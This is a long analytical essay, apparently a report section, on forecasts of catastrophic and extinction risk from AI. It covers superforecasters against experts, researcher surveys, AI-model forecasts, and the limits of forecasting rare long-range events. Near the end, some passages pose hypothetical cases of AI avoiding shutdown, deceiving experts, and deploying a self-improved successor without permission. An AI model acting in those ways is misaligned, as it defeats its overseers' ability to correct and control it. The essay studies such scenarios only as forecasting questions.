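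For the years to the end of 2030, though, LEAP's experts gave about 50% more risk per year than the XPT's AI experts did. They gave 0.3% for the four and a half years that were left, while the XPT's AI experts had given 0.35% for eight years. The two groups differed mainly about the decades after 2030.

LEAP's experts were also less worried than the XPT's experts about catastrophes in general. They gave a 10% chance of one from any cause by 2100, close to the 9% from the XPT's superforecasters and half the 20% from its experts. This suggests that the XPT recruited experts who were unusually pessimistic about the whole century, not just about AI.

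FRI's summary of the survey doesn't give the superforecasters' medians for catastrophe, so we can't tell from it whether they still disagreed with the experts. It does give forecasts for a much smaller disaster, in which an event driven by AI kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. Superforecasters put the chance of this at 70%, experts at 62% and the public at 35%. Assuming such an event happens, both superforecasters and experts gave a 50% chance that it would happen by 2035. They most often expected it to come from AI errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks.

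In 2026, superforecasters were slightly more likely than experts to expect serious harm from AI. The two groups disagree about whether the harm could become millions of times larger. Experts thought the smaller event was about 30 times as likely as a catastrophe by 2050. Some forecasters wrote that they expected early disasters to lead to protective rules before anything could kill a tenth of humanity, much as some skeptics had argued in 2023.

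Superforecasters' opinions have also changed since LEAP began. The Forecasting Research Institute has asked panelists more than once which past technology AI's impact will most resemble by 2040. Superforecasters most often chose a "technology of the decade" in the first survey, but by spring 2026 they most often chose a "technology of the century", like electricity. Their 2022 forecasts of catastrophe may therefore be out of date.

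### Surveys of AI researchers

LEAP's members agreed to join a forecasting panel. To reach researchers with no particular interest in forecasting, Grace, Sandkühler, Stewart and their colleagues surveyed people who had published in leading AI conferences and journals. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports the 2,778 responses they received in autumn 2023. Depending on the wording of the question, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction.

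In one version of a survey question, 1,321 AI researchers estimated the probability that AI will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median was 5% and the mean 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The mean is more than three times the median because a minority gave very high numbers.

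The researchers' 5% is close to the 3% that the XPT's AI experts gave for extinction by 2100. However, the researchers' question set no deadline and also counted a future in which people survive without any power, so it is unclear how much of their 5% was for extinction this century. The similarity still suggests that concern about AI isn't confined to people who work on existential risk.

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that about 20,000 researchers were invited to take the survey, which makes the response rate roughly 14%. The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich declined because the questions assumed that machines would reach a high level of intelligence. If many others declined for the same reason, the survey overstates researchers' concern. Half of those who answered put the risk at 5% or more. Depending on what the rest believe, the share of all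 invited researchers who would do so could be anywhere from 7% to 93%. The real figure is surely well inside those limits, but the survey alone isn't enough to determine it.

University College London (UCL) ran a larger survey in the summer of 2024, with 4,260 researchers. Tech Brew (2025) reports that 54% saw more benefits than risks in AI, 33% thought the two were about equal and 9% saw more risks. The UCL team also asked an open question, "What worries you most about AI?", and coded the answers by hand. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* concludes that researchers are generally not concerned about this threat.

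This contradicts Grace and colleagues less than it seems to. A researcher who gives extinction a 5% chance may still worry more about misinformation, which is already happening, and think AI will probably do more good than harm. The open-ended question shows what researchers have on their minds, not what probability they would give to extinction if asked.

Both surveys are old by the standards of AI. In July 2025, Grace replied to *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* (AlexChalk, 2025) that results from a 2024 round should be out soon, but papers from 2026 still use the 2023 figures for comparison. The newest survey is about policy. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the researchers questioned want to slow or stop the development of frontier AI, but a person could favor that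 whether they put the risk of extinction at 1% or 50%.

Groups that meet because they are interested in extinction risk give far higher estimates than researchers do. In February 2026, 59 people at a private meeting for leaders in existential-risk work gave a median of 25% for extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. At a public event on the subject at Harvard, the audience's median answer beforehand was between 40% and 60%. The organizers had adapted a question to which researchers answered 5%, but they changed the wording slightly and offered ranges to choose from. Few people in that audience can have known more about AI than the researchers. An interest in extinction risk therefore seems to raise a group's estimate much more than knowledge of AI does.

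### Skilled forecasters who are more worried

Not all accurate forecasters give low estimates. In October 2024, Samotsvety, a small group with strong results in forecasting competitions, estimated a 10% chance that AI would kill more than a million people in a single year within the next ten years. The six forecasters' answers were 1%, 2%, 10%, 16%, 35% and 40%. One forecaster said they wavered between 0.2% and 20%.

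The forecaster behind one explanation gave a 40% chance that superintelligence would arrive within ten years. If it did, there would be a 70% chance of a million deaths, and otherwise 20%:

0.4 × 70% + 0.6 × 20% = 40%

Samotsvety's 10% covers misuse of AI and wars fought with AI, as well as AI takeover. Samotsvety counted such wars under both "AI" and "war". The XPT's threshold for a catastrophe is also more than 800 times higher than a million deaths.

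The difference in definitions probably doesn't explain everything. In an earlier exercise, 13 Samotsvety forecasters gave a takeover by misaligned AI a much higher chance than the XPT's superforecasters gave to an AI catastrophe. Most of the 13 had at least read Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI, which the group discussed over several weekly meetings, and about five had some expertise in AI. This may have made them better informed than the typical superforecaster. But they were a small group who had chosen to work together and talked regularly, so their forecasts weren't independent.

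One of Samotsvety's forecasters also cited Metaculus, a public forecasting platform, whose users gave AI a 5% chance of killing a tenth of humanity by 2100. The LEAP experts' median two years later was the same. The respondents to the AI Digest survey, who had predicted several 2025 benchmark scores well, were mostly very worried. Epoch AI describes them, with some simplification, as junior AI professionals. Half of them expected AI to outdo humans at every task by 2030.

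Good short-range forecasters can therefore hold a wide range of views on AI risk. The XPT's superforecasters had a low median estimate, but other good forecasters, with different friends and reading, have arrived at much higher estimates.

### What AI models forecast

In September 2026, FRI launched a dashboard of risk forecasts made by AI models. For each question, it shows the median forecast of four models, which at launch were OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and Opus 5. Their median forecast for the risk of an AI catastrophe on the XPT's scale was 0.47% by the end of 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100.

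These numbers are very close to the XPT AI experts' 0.35%, 5% and 12%. For a catastrophe from any cause by 2100, the models gave 19% and the XPT's experts 20%. The models' training data probably included material about the tournament, along with years of argument about AI risk. If so, the match may partly reflect that material, and it would be a mistake to treat the models' forecasts as independent support for the experts' view.

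The models' forecasts for 2050 also differed from one another, ranging from 1.5% (Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra). When FRI asked the models to suppose that AI would improve faster over the next six months than they expected, their forecast for 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42. LEAP's experts also associated faster progress with more danger.

The Forecasting Research Institute cites ForecastBench as a reason to take these forecasts seriously, because an AI system has probably matched superforecasters there. That result supports trusting AI on questions like the benchmark's, which are about ordinary events and soon have answers, more than it supports trusting the dashboard. One reason is that the system that matched superforecasters came from another company. Another is that skill on ordinary questions doesn't guarantee reliability about catastrophe. Superforecasters put the risk by 2100 at 2.13%,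 while the models put it at 12.3%. Both figures can't be right, so at least one of these forecasters must be good at ordinary questions and badly wrong about catastrophe.

A much larger group of models gave similar results. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how 241 models from 33 developers answered the researchers' question about extinction or disempowerment. Each model answered five times, and their figure of 10% is twice the human researchers' median. The large number of models is weaker evidence than it seems, since many of them learned from much of the same text.

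### How the wording changes the answers

The largest known effect of wording comes from FRI's survey of the public. The median estimate of extinction risk was 5% among people who gave percentages, but 1 in 15 million, or 750,000 times lower, among those who gave odds such as "1 in 1,000". The two versions also showed people different examples of probabilities, which may have caused some of the difference.

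An FRI employee, commenting in a personal capacity, thought the effect would be weaker in the tournament, since most experts already had a view and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. But even a weak effect could matter, because the experts' median for extinction was only eight times the superforecasters'. On a logarithmic scale, that is less than a sixth of the change in the public's answers. If percentages raised the experts' forecasts and hardly affected the superforecasters', the format could account for much of the gap. Asking both groups the question in odds would show whether it does.

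The organizers showed participants seven earlier estimates of AI risk, which may also have influenced their forecasts. Four were 5%, and the others were 10%, "0 to 10%" and 0.05%. One participant, who had put extinction from AI at 22%, suspected that many others didn't want to go above 10% because they saw it as the highest respectable answer. Superforecasters saw the same list and mostly stayed far below 5%, so it can explain the gap only if experts gave it more weight.

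A small change in a definition can also change one group's estimate and not the other's. In the survey after the XPT, the AI experts' median estimate for extinction by 2100 was 6% when they were asked to assume AGI by 2070. When FRI asked them to assume "transformative AI" instead, which it defined by growth in world output of more than 15% in a year, their median fell to 3%, while the superforecasters' stayed at 1%. The experts' estimate went from six times the superforecasters' to three times.

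The choice of threshold makes an even bigger difference. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports on 272 experts who rated 24 kinds of AI risk in late 2025. They gave 18 of the 24 more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if the world carried on as usual. With practical safeguards, five were still above 10%. These estimates are far higher than the 0.3% from LEAP's experts, but here a catastrophe could mean a million deaths or $100 billion in losses.

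LEAP's question about smaller disasters used the same $100 billion threshold. Its experts gave a 62% chance of such an event by 2050 and, if it happened, a 25% chance that it would come by 2031, which implies about a 16% chance by 2031. Experts in the other study gave 18 separate risks a chance above 10% each by 2030. They were different people, and they were rating broad problems such as unemployment and environmental harm, which can cost $100 billion without the single disaster LEAP asked about.

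People sometimes misreport survey answers. In 2025, FRI announced that LEAP's experts gave a 23% chance to rapid AI progress by 2030. The experts had instead forecast what share of the panel would choose the rapid scenario, in December 2030, as the closest match to reality. Readers, including the blogger titotal, pointed out that a share of votes isn't a probability. A panelist could forecast 23% while being almost certain that most of the panel would not choose "rapid". FRI corrected the report. Combining the 23% with the 10% risk of catastrophe in the rapid scenario would repeat the mistake, because it treats the 23% as the probability of that scenario.

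### How much of the gap comes from the sample

By the best available estimate, replacing the XPT's AI experts with LEAP's removes half of the gap with superforecasters on a logarithmic scale and about 70% of it in percentage points. The XPT's AI experts forecast a 12% chance of catastrophe by 2100, which is 5.6 times the superforecasters' 2.13%. LEAP's experts forecast 5%, or 2.3 times the superforecasters' figure.

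AI improved greatly in the four years between the two expert forecasts. If that made experts more worried, a panel like LEAP's would have given less than 5% in 2022, and the choice of experts would explain more than half of the gap. If experts became calmer as they got used to powerful AI, the choice of experts would explain less. LEAP's forecasts support the first possibility, since its experts expected more risk when they assumed faster progress.

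LEAP's experts might also have given lower numbers because many of them are economists or policy specialists who know less about how AI works. But when FRI compared the four kinds of expert on questions about AI progress, it found significant differences in only 32 of 408 comparisons (7.8%), and chance alone would produce about 5%. Those questions weren't about catastrophe, so computer scientists could still be more worried about it than economists.

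So roughly half of the 2022 gap, and possibly more, probably came from which experts FRI recruited. Knowledge of AI could explain up to the other half, but some of that may come from question wording or from remaining selection, since LEAP's members also chose to take part. This estimate applies only to catastrophe. The XPT gap was wider for extinction, and the survey of AI researchers is too vague about dates and outcomes to provide the missing comparison.

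## Whether forecasting skill carries over to unprecedented long-range events

Even the experts on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) put the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at more than twice the superforecasters' figure, so a reader who wants a single number still has to decide whom to trust. Many people choose the superforecasters because of their track record. But that record supports their 0.38% for extinction only if all of these premises hold:

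1. Superforecasters are accurate on short-range questions.
2. Their skill is general enough to cover technical subjects like AI.
3. The skill survives when the question is decades away.
4. It survives when the probabilities are very small.
5. It survives when nothing like the event has ever happened.

If one of these fails, the 0.38% forecast could still be right, but readers would have to judge it by the superforecasters' arguments, as they would anyone else's forecast, rather than by their track record.

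### Short-range accuracy and general skill

The evidence for superforecasters' short-range accuracy is strong. Those in the Good Judgment Project kept their lead from one year to the next and beat intelligence analysts who had classified information, and Karvetski found them well calibrated. But Karvetski's questions stayed open for an average of 214 days, and most questions in the original tournaments resolved within two years. A forecast made in 2022 about the year 2100 spans 78 years, about 130 times that 214-day average.

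It's less clear how general the skill is. The questions in the original contest were the kind that intelligence analysts face. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* quotes the researchers' finding that the best forecasters outscored the others on political knowledge as well as intelligence. Some of what looks like general skill may therefore be knowledge of the subject, and superforecasters may know less about machine learning than about politics.

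Comparisons on technical subjects are mixed. Superforecasters tied with experts forecasting in their own fields on the 38 XPT questions that had resolved by mid-2025. They did worse than the experts on AI benchmarks, better on hydrogen and carbon capture, and perhaps slightly better on the laboratory experiment with novices. A tie is impressive for generalists, since nobody had selected the experts for accuracy. But it gives no reason to prefer the superforecasters when the two groups disagree about a technical subject.

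AI may also be unusually hard for superforecasters to predict. Alexander calls it a forecasting anomaly, because techniques that work well elsewhere seem to fail and top forecasters have underestimated its progress every year. Some experts don't think this problem exists.

### Forecasts over 25 years

Luke Muehlhauser examined old long-range forecasts for Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be*. His main finding, quoted in *How feasible is long range forecasting*, is that it is hard to learn much from them. Many are too vague to check, and few include a probability. For example, a 1980 forecast that the world's population would reach 6.35 billion in 2000 is precise, but it doesn't show how confident the forecaster was.

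As a side project to the research for *Expert Political Judgment*, Tetlock had collected a small set of long-range forecasts that included probabilities. Those covering up to 25 years had all reached their end dates by 2022. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) scored them in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*.

Thirteen people in 1988 and 34 in 1997 estimated how likely various countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers and prove it with a test explosion within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also forecast which countries would lose territory to secession or have their borders redrawn. Tetlock picked cases where change was plausible but unusual. Three of the countries became declared nuclear powers: India and Pakistan in 1998, and North Korea in 2006. Borders changed in 9 of the 40 cases.

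Fifteen of the forecasters counted as specialists on nuclear proliferation and nine as specialists on borders. The others were highly educated generalists. None held the title of superforecaster because it didn't yet exist. The table gives their average Brier scores, where lower is better. These scores count the squared error for only one of the two possible outcomes, so a 50/50 forecast scores 0.25.

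| Forecasts of | Made by | 5 years | 10 years | 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Specialists | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Nuclear weapons | Others | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Nuclear weapons | A rule that nothing changes | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Borders | Specialists | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders | Others | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders | A rule that nothing changes | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.23 |

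Accuracy fell as forecasts looked further ahead, and errors grew about 2.5 times as fast for borders as for nuclear weapons. But even at 25 years, everyone was more accurate than a rule that predicted no change, and more accurate than a rule based on the actual rate of change, which forecasters couldn't have known in advance. On average, the proliferation specialists gave a 72% chance to the countries that acquired nuclear weapons within 25 years and 9% to those that didn't. The other forecasters gave 52% and 13%.

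So some forecasting skill can last for 25 years. Tetlock and colleagues claim little more than that. They chose slow-moving subjects to give forecasters a fair chance, the period was fairly calm, and the specialists' lead depends on a handful of people and three countries. The specialists still led when the forecasts were rescored as if Iran had also built a bomb.

They also projected the scores further ahead. Forecasts about borders would be no better than a coin flip soon after 50 years, while forecasts about nuclear weapons would still be better than one after 100. The projection assumes that accuracy will keep declining as it did between 1988 and 2022, so it would be a poor guide if AI made the world change much faster.

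The study supports superforecasters only indirectly, because the people who did best were specialists. Superforecasters might have matched them. Choosing people for forecasting skill improves accuracy by 25% to 40% over short periods, but this study didn't test whether the gain lasts for decades.

Habits that work over short periods could even do harm over long ones. Sempere (2023), in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress*, gives the example of expecting things to change more slowly than they seem to be changing. Suppose an event has a 1% chance of happening each year. Its chance of happening at least once in T years is

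1 − (1 − 0.01)ᵀ

If an event has a 1% chance of happening each year, a prediction that it won't happen will be right 99% of the time for the next year but wrong 54% of the time over 78 years. Most of the people in Tetlock's study who gave an event at least a 10% chance over five years raised their forecasts for longer periods by less than a constant yearly chance implies. The XPT's superforecasters did raise their forecasts of extinction, from 0.0001% by 2030 to 0.38% by 2100, but there is no way to check whether they raised them enough.

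### Very small probabilities

Take 100 independent events that a forecaster thinks are very unlikely. If each has a 3% chance, the probability that none of them happens is

0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 5%

If each has a 0.38% chance, it is

0.9962¹⁰⁰ ≈ 68%

If none of the 100 events happens, that is fairly good evidence for the lower estimate of 0.38%, favoring it by a factor of about 14. But if one happens, the result is hard to interpret, because even at 0.38% there is a 32% chance of at least one.

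To tell a 3% rate from a 0.38% rate, with no more than a 5% chance of error either way, a researcher would need 208 independent events and would conclude that the rate is 3% if at least three of them happened. For probabilities ten times smaller, the test would take about 2,100 events. The XPT had 38 questions with known answers, and most weren't about events this rare. Even if all 38 had been, and none of the events had happened, that result would have been less than three times as likely under the lower rate as under the higher one.

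The test would be even harder with real questions. A single crisis could settle several of ten questions about different countries using nuclear weapons, so the ten outcomes aren't independent. Forecasters also give different probabilities to different questions, and one person might be too confident about wars and too cautious about epidemics, so the errors would partly cancel out.

Superforecasters' calibration on ordinary questions can't show that 0.38% is a better estimate than 1% or 2%. In Karvetski's data, their probabilities differed from the actual frequencies by 1.4 percentage points on average. This is excellent for a forecast of 20%, but it is almost four times the 0.38% forecast. The average covers the whole range of probabilities, so superforecasters may well do better near zero, but it can't show whether they do.

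They also earned their title under a scoring rule that hardly rewards this skill. Suppose an event has a 3% chance and a forecaster always gives such events 0.38%. By the usual two-square Brier score, the error costs an average of

2 × (0.03 − 0.0038)² ≈ 0.0014

per question. Superforecasters' average score in Karvetski's data was 0.166, so a forecaster could underestimate every rare event eightfold and still rank near the top. Tetlock and colleagues recommend the logarithmic score for catastrophes for this reason.

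The people who developed superforecasting designed it to help intelligence analysts make better probability judgments, not to forecast unprecedented long-range events. Nassim Taleb, who writes about rare and extreme events, and several co-authors accused the program of trying to estimate extreme risks through sports-like tournaments. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022) replied that this had never been the goal, and that helping analysts required questions with quick answers. They describe superforecasting as aiming for many correct warnings with few false alarms, while Taleb's group wants to alert people to risks to the whole system, even if that means many false alarms.

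Even the 25-year study doesn't show how well people estimate small probabilities. Participants had to give probabilities in multiples of 10%, and Tetlock told them to answer 0% if they thought the chance was closer to zero than to 10%. As a result, 65% of answers were 0%. Someone who believed the chance was 4% and someone who believed it was 0.1% would both have answered 0% and received the same score.

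Researchers have since proposed better ways of asking. In one method, which Karger helped develop, forecasters first say whether an event will ever happen. Then, assuming it will, they give the dates by which it is 25%, 50% and 75% likely to have happened. This lets them give near-term probabilities as close to zero as they like. A commenter on FRI's plans suggests, in *Identify and validate better methods of eliciting low-probability forecasts*, using "1 in X" formats and comparisons between risks. The commenter also proposes recalculating the XPT results without the people who handle small probabilities badly.

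When FRI surveyed the public, people gave answers 750,000 times lower if asked for odds instead of percentages. But a better question format can only help people express what they believe. In his interview with Rodriguez and Harris, Karger says there is very little research on whether people's forecasts of unlikely events are accurate.

Simulated worlds could be used to test whether people or AI systems can tell a 3% chance from a 0.38% one. Researchers can replay a simulation as often as they like, so they can measure how often something happens instead of seeing only one outcome. Alexander reports that FRI is testing AI forecasters on *Freeciv*, a strategy game in which players build civilizations, to study conditional and causal forecasts. Success in a game would still leave open whether a forecaster could do the same for the real world.

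### Events without precedent

Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, which makes nuclear war one of the closest comparisons to an AI catastrophe in the older data. The 1997 group estimated the chance that someone would do so:

| Within | Proliferation specialists | Others |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 5% | 13% |
| 25 years | 11% | 18% |
| 50 years | 29% | 30% |
| 100 years | 40% | 42% |

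No nuclear war happened in the first 25 years, so the specialists have the better score so far. This is only slight evidence that they understood the risk better, because they put the chance of no war at 89% and the others put it at 82%. Tetlock and colleagues point out that the true risk might have been 5% a year, in which case the world was lucky. At that rate, the chance of avoiding a war for 25 years is about 28%, which isn't especially low.

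The longer forecasts are more relevant to AI. The specialists had been more accurate about which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but their 50-year and 100-year forecasts of nuclear war were almost the same as everyone else's. Knowing who was more accurate therefore doesn't narrow the uncertainty about nuclear war by 2097.

The Forecasting Research Institute tested this more directly by comparing XPT participants' accuracy on the 38 questions with their estimates of various risks by 2100. If forecasting skill led people to low estimates, the most accurate quarter of participants should have given lower ones than the least accurate quarter, but there was no such pattern. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

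This counts against a strong link between short-range skill and low estimates of extinction risk, but the test could easily have missed a moderate one. XPT participants were almost all skilled, and the most and least accurate types of participant differed by only 0.18 standard deviations. Similarly, height is a weak predictor of who scores the most points among professional basketball players, even though it matters a lot for who becomes a professional.

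Accuracy on 38 questions is also a noisy measure of skill, and each participant answered only some of them. Suppose a quarter of the variation in scores came from skill and the rest from luck. A true correlation of 0.3 between skill and risk estimates would then shrink to

0.3 × √0.25 = 0.15

With 169 people, a study would find a correlation of this size statistically significant only about half the time.

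The choice of questions probably mattered too. Before the results were in, Karger compared the third of participants who were most worried about AI with the third who were least worried. Their short-range forecasts were surprisingly similar, so the two groups would get similar scores however much they disagreed about 2100. Karger thinks this may be because an exponential curve looks much like a flat line near its start. He also notes that economists still don't know how much the internet has contributed to economic growth over the past 30 years, and that forecasting what AI will do over the next 30 is even harder.

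For the questions on which superforecasters earned their title, it is a much better measure of skill than these 38 questions, because it reflects years of forecasting. On the XPT's questions, though, they were no more accurate overall than experts answering in their own fields.

In their journal article, Karger and colleagues, who organized the XPT, acknowledge limits on what skilled forecasters can achieve with rare or unprecedented events. They don't say that forecasting skill carries over to long-range events of this kind.

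### The same premises for experts

None of this makes the AI experts' 3% more reliable. The reason to trust them is their knowledge of AI, but that knowledge helps only if it leads to accurate forecasts over decades, at small probabilities and without precedents. They have no track record in any of these conditions. They predicted progress on AI benchmarks better than superforecasters did, but still underestimated it.

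The 25-year study is somewhat encouraging for experts, but only on nuclear proliferation, one of its two subjects. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that proliferation specialists had more solid science to work with, because engineers know what building a nuclear bomb requires, while political scientists have no comparable account of why borders change.

A forecast of extinction from AI draws on both kinds of knowledge. Whether AI will be able to do a certain task by a certain date looks more like the question about bombs. Whether governments and companies will notice and stop a dangerous system looks more like the question about borders, where specialists had no advantage. Nardo similarly argues that many methods for forecasting technical progress can't be applied to politics, or give wrong answers when they are. Since the XPT groups disagreed more about AI's effects than about its abilities,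 much of their dispute may be about the questions on which technical expertise helps least.

Tetlock and colleagues found that specialists in nuclear proliferation were less prone than other forecasters to exaggerate nuclear dangers. When the specialists gave a country more than a 50% chance of going nuclear, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for the others. They also thought nuclear war within ten years less likely than the others did. The researchers had expected some exaggeration from specialists, as skeptics may, because specialists have a career interest in making their subject look important.

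Assuming the same of AI experts would be risky. The proliferation specialists judged about 20 countries each, most of which never built a bomb, so predicting bombs too often would have hurt their scores. There is no such check on AI experts answering a question about extinction.

Even if neither group has an adequate record, Karger warns against assuming that the truth lies between their forecasts. Both forecasts may be too high, if people can't tell a one-in-a-million chance from 1%, or both may be too low. Who agreed to take part could also have distorted either figure. Three superforecasters told Karger they wouldn't take part because they thought the experts were wrong about these risks, so the XPT may have missed some of the least worried superforecasters. It may also have missed some of the most worried experts, who would rather have spent the time trying to reduce the risks.

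### What the 2030 questions could show

More XPT questions will resolve in 2030, about eight years after participants answered them. FRI will then be able to check whether the people who were accurate over two or three years were still accurate over eight, and whether the most accurate forecasters over eight years have different views of existential risk. The additional questions should also make its measure of skill less noisy.

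Some of the questions won't help much in choosing between the groups. Both expected about two international public health emergencies with at least 10,000 deaths by 2030, so the result won't favor either group much. The forecasts of catastrophe are even less useful. Superforecasters gave a 0.01% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030, and the AI experts gave 0.35%. If none occurs, a reader who began 50% confident in each group should become 50.1% confident in the superforecasters. The questions about AI's effects on jobs and the economy could help more, because the groups disagreed more about those.

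Poor results in 2030 would be more informative than good ones. If superforecasters' or experts' forecasts are no longer accurate after eight years, their forecasts for 2100 are unlikely to be accurate either. Good results would cover only about a tenth of the time between the tournament and the end of the century, on questions about outcomes much less extreme than human extinction.

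## Explanations from how people reason about rare events

Roughly half of the 2022 gap on AI catastrophe probably came from which experts FRI recruited. But the people who took part still disagreed after months of argument. Misunderstanding is a poor explanation, because participants in the 2023 collaboration could state most of each other's case. The two groups may reason differently about events that have never happened. They may start from different assumptions, trust different kinds of argument, look for evidence that supports their existing views, follow their peers, or rely on habits that work better on ordinary questions.

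### Different starting points

Both groups in the 2023 collaboration agreed that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claim was extraordinary, as Rosenberg and colleagues point out. The skeptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly. Humanity has existed for hundreds of thousands of years, so they were surprised by the claim that AI would end it within a lifetime. The concerned group thought first of the large mammals that died out on most continents after humans arrived. They would be surprised if people survived for long alongside something much more intelligent.

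Comparisons like these can lead to very different numbers. Under Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for events without precedent, something that has not happened in n periods has a 1 in (n + 2) chance of happening in the next. If humanity has survived 2,000 centuries, the rule puts its chance of dying out in the next one at 1 in 2,002, or about 0.05%. Someone who instead compares AI to the arrival of a more intelligent species, and assumes that a quarter of species die out when that happens, would start at 25%.

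The skeptics began the collaboration at a median of 0.1% and the concerned group at 25%. Bayes' rule, the mathematically correct way to revise a probability, shows why shared evidence may not bring such people together. In terms of odds, it is

new odds = old odds × Bayes factor

The Bayes factor is how many times likelier the evidence is if a catastrophe is coming than if it isn't. Suppose both groups see evidence with a factor of three:

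- For a skeptic, 0.1% means odds of 1 to 999. These become 3 to 999, or about 0.3%.
- For a concerned person, 25% means odds of 1 to 3. These become 3 to 3, or 50%.

Both people have applied the rule correctly and agree on how strong the evidence is, but the gap between their estimates has doubled, from about 25 percentage points to about 50. After six independent pieces of evidence this strong, the skeptic would be at 42% and the concerned person at 99.6%. Enough evidence would bring their estimates together, but a debate about 2100 is unlikely to produce that much.

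Two people who differ only in their starting points should multiply their odds by about the same factor when they see the same evidence, and should never move in opposite directions. One pair in the collaboration came close to this. If an evaluator found by 2030 that AI could sustain itself and avoid shutdown, Flint, a skeptic, would go from 1.1% to 1.3%, and Riley, in the concerned group, would go from 30% to 35%. Their odds would rise by factors of 1.18 and 1.26, so they interpret the finding almost identically, but they would still be more than 30 percentage points apart.

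Different starting points can't fully explain the participants' other answers. Even within each group, participants disagreed about whether very fast economic growth would be a good or a bad sign. The concerned group's median risk estimate would be 6% if leading alignment researchers became much less worried and 32% if they didn't, a sevenfold difference in odds. The skeptics' median would be 0.1% in both cases. The groups therefore also disagree about what counts as evidence.

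Wesley, in the concerned group, argued that when different comparisons give different starting points, people should be less confident in any one of them. This is a strong argument against very low forecasts. Someone who gives 90% weight to the 0.05% from humanity's survival record and 10% weight to the 25% from displaced species gets about 2.5%. To stay at the skeptics' final median of 0.12%, they would have to give the displaced species less than 0.3% weight. A skeptic can reply that 25% is the wrong number for that comparison, because mammoths didn't design humans and couldn't regulate them.

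The starting assumptions may also go beyond AI, since the Forecasting Research Institute found that tournament participants who worried more about AI also worried more about other risks. In the interview by Rodriguez and Harris, Karger suggests it could help to ask how close the world came to nuclear catastrophe during the Cold War. Since AI played no part in that danger, if people who are worried about AI also think the Cold War was a narrow escape, they probably have a general belief about how well institutions cope with danger.

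### Arguments and demonstrations

The skeptics distrusted forecasts that rest on several steps of theory. Blake told Wesley that "whenever theory hits reality, reality usually overwhelms theory", unless the theory has a solid basis such as mathematics. Gus was wary of thought experiments after spending time on them at college. Blake also quoted an admission in a paper on AI risk that researchers can't yet check its main arguments by observation or by mathematics they trust.

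Some of the concerned participants understood this objection well. When FRI asked for the best skeptical arguments, Stella wrote that the case for existential risk often relies on long arguments about vague concepts such as "intelligence", and that such arguments are often wrong. But Wesley denied that the case was long or complicated. He said people are trying to build something that could kill everyone if it wanted to, seem to be making progress, and don't know how to control what it would want.

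A similar divide exists among AI experts. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 academics, engineers and safety researchers and found two clusters of beliefs. People in the first cluster saw AI as a controllable tool. They tended to think that future systems would have no goals of their own, that people could always switch them off, and that talk of catastrophe was overstated. People in the second saw AI as an agent that could slip out of control, and expected advanced systems to develop a drive to preserve themselves. Field connects this divide to Steinhardt's distinction between engineers, who usually start from problems in existing systems, and people with a more philosophical approach, who reason about the limits of very advanced systems and will consider thought experiments that no current system could carry out.

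Public debates about AI show something similar. *Why They Disagree* (2025) used language models to break down the arguments that well-known optimists and pessimists made on the Lex Fridman podcast. The two sides hardly differed in their moral values. The paper traces their dispute over existential risk to different beliefs about whether the behavior of complex systems comes from design or emerges without anyone planning it. FRI's skeptics also talked about complexity, but thought it would protect people. The podcast study covers only the reasons people gave in public, which may not be why they hold their views.

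If distrust of theory keeps the skeptics' forecasts low, real demonstrations of dangerous behavior should raise them. Rosenberg and colleagues believe they would, and the evaluator's finding would indeed take the median skeptic from about 0.1% to 1%. But two other demonstrations would change very little. The skeptics in this table were the ones in the middle of their group when FRI ranked answers by value of information:

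| Demonstration by 2030 | Skeptic | Risk now | Risk if it happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| A leading AI model can deceive human experts for a sustained period | Blake | 0.20% | 0.22% |
| An AI writes software that is better than itself at writing AI software, and deploys it without permission | Ash | 0.10% | 0.12% |

The demonstrated behaviors are close to those the theories predict, so distrust of theory can't fully explain the disagreement between the groups. Blake and Ash could accept the demonstrations and still doubt that such behavior would lead to extinction. Zoe, the concerned participant in the middle of her group, would even lower her estimate from 21% to 18% given the deception result.

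Rosenberg and colleagues want to know whether the skeptics also distrust theoretical arguments in other debates, and whether people who trust such arguments tend to forecast accurately. If the skeptics readily accepted long theoretical arguments about economics, for example, their distrust of the argument for AI extinction risk would need another explanation.

### Looking for confirmation

If participants were looking for confirming evidence, as Karger and colleagues suggest, the distant deadline made this easier. Forecasters who ignore awkward facts about 2100 may never find out they were wrong, as they soon would with next month's election.

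The evidence concerns only people who strongly believed in AI risk. These participants overestimated how worried others were, which could be the ordinary false-consensus effect. Their forecasts were also extreme for the distant future but not for the near future. This could simply reflect a sincere belief that AI will become dangerous only once it surpasses humans, which would lead to ordinary forecasts for 2024 and alarming ones for 2100.

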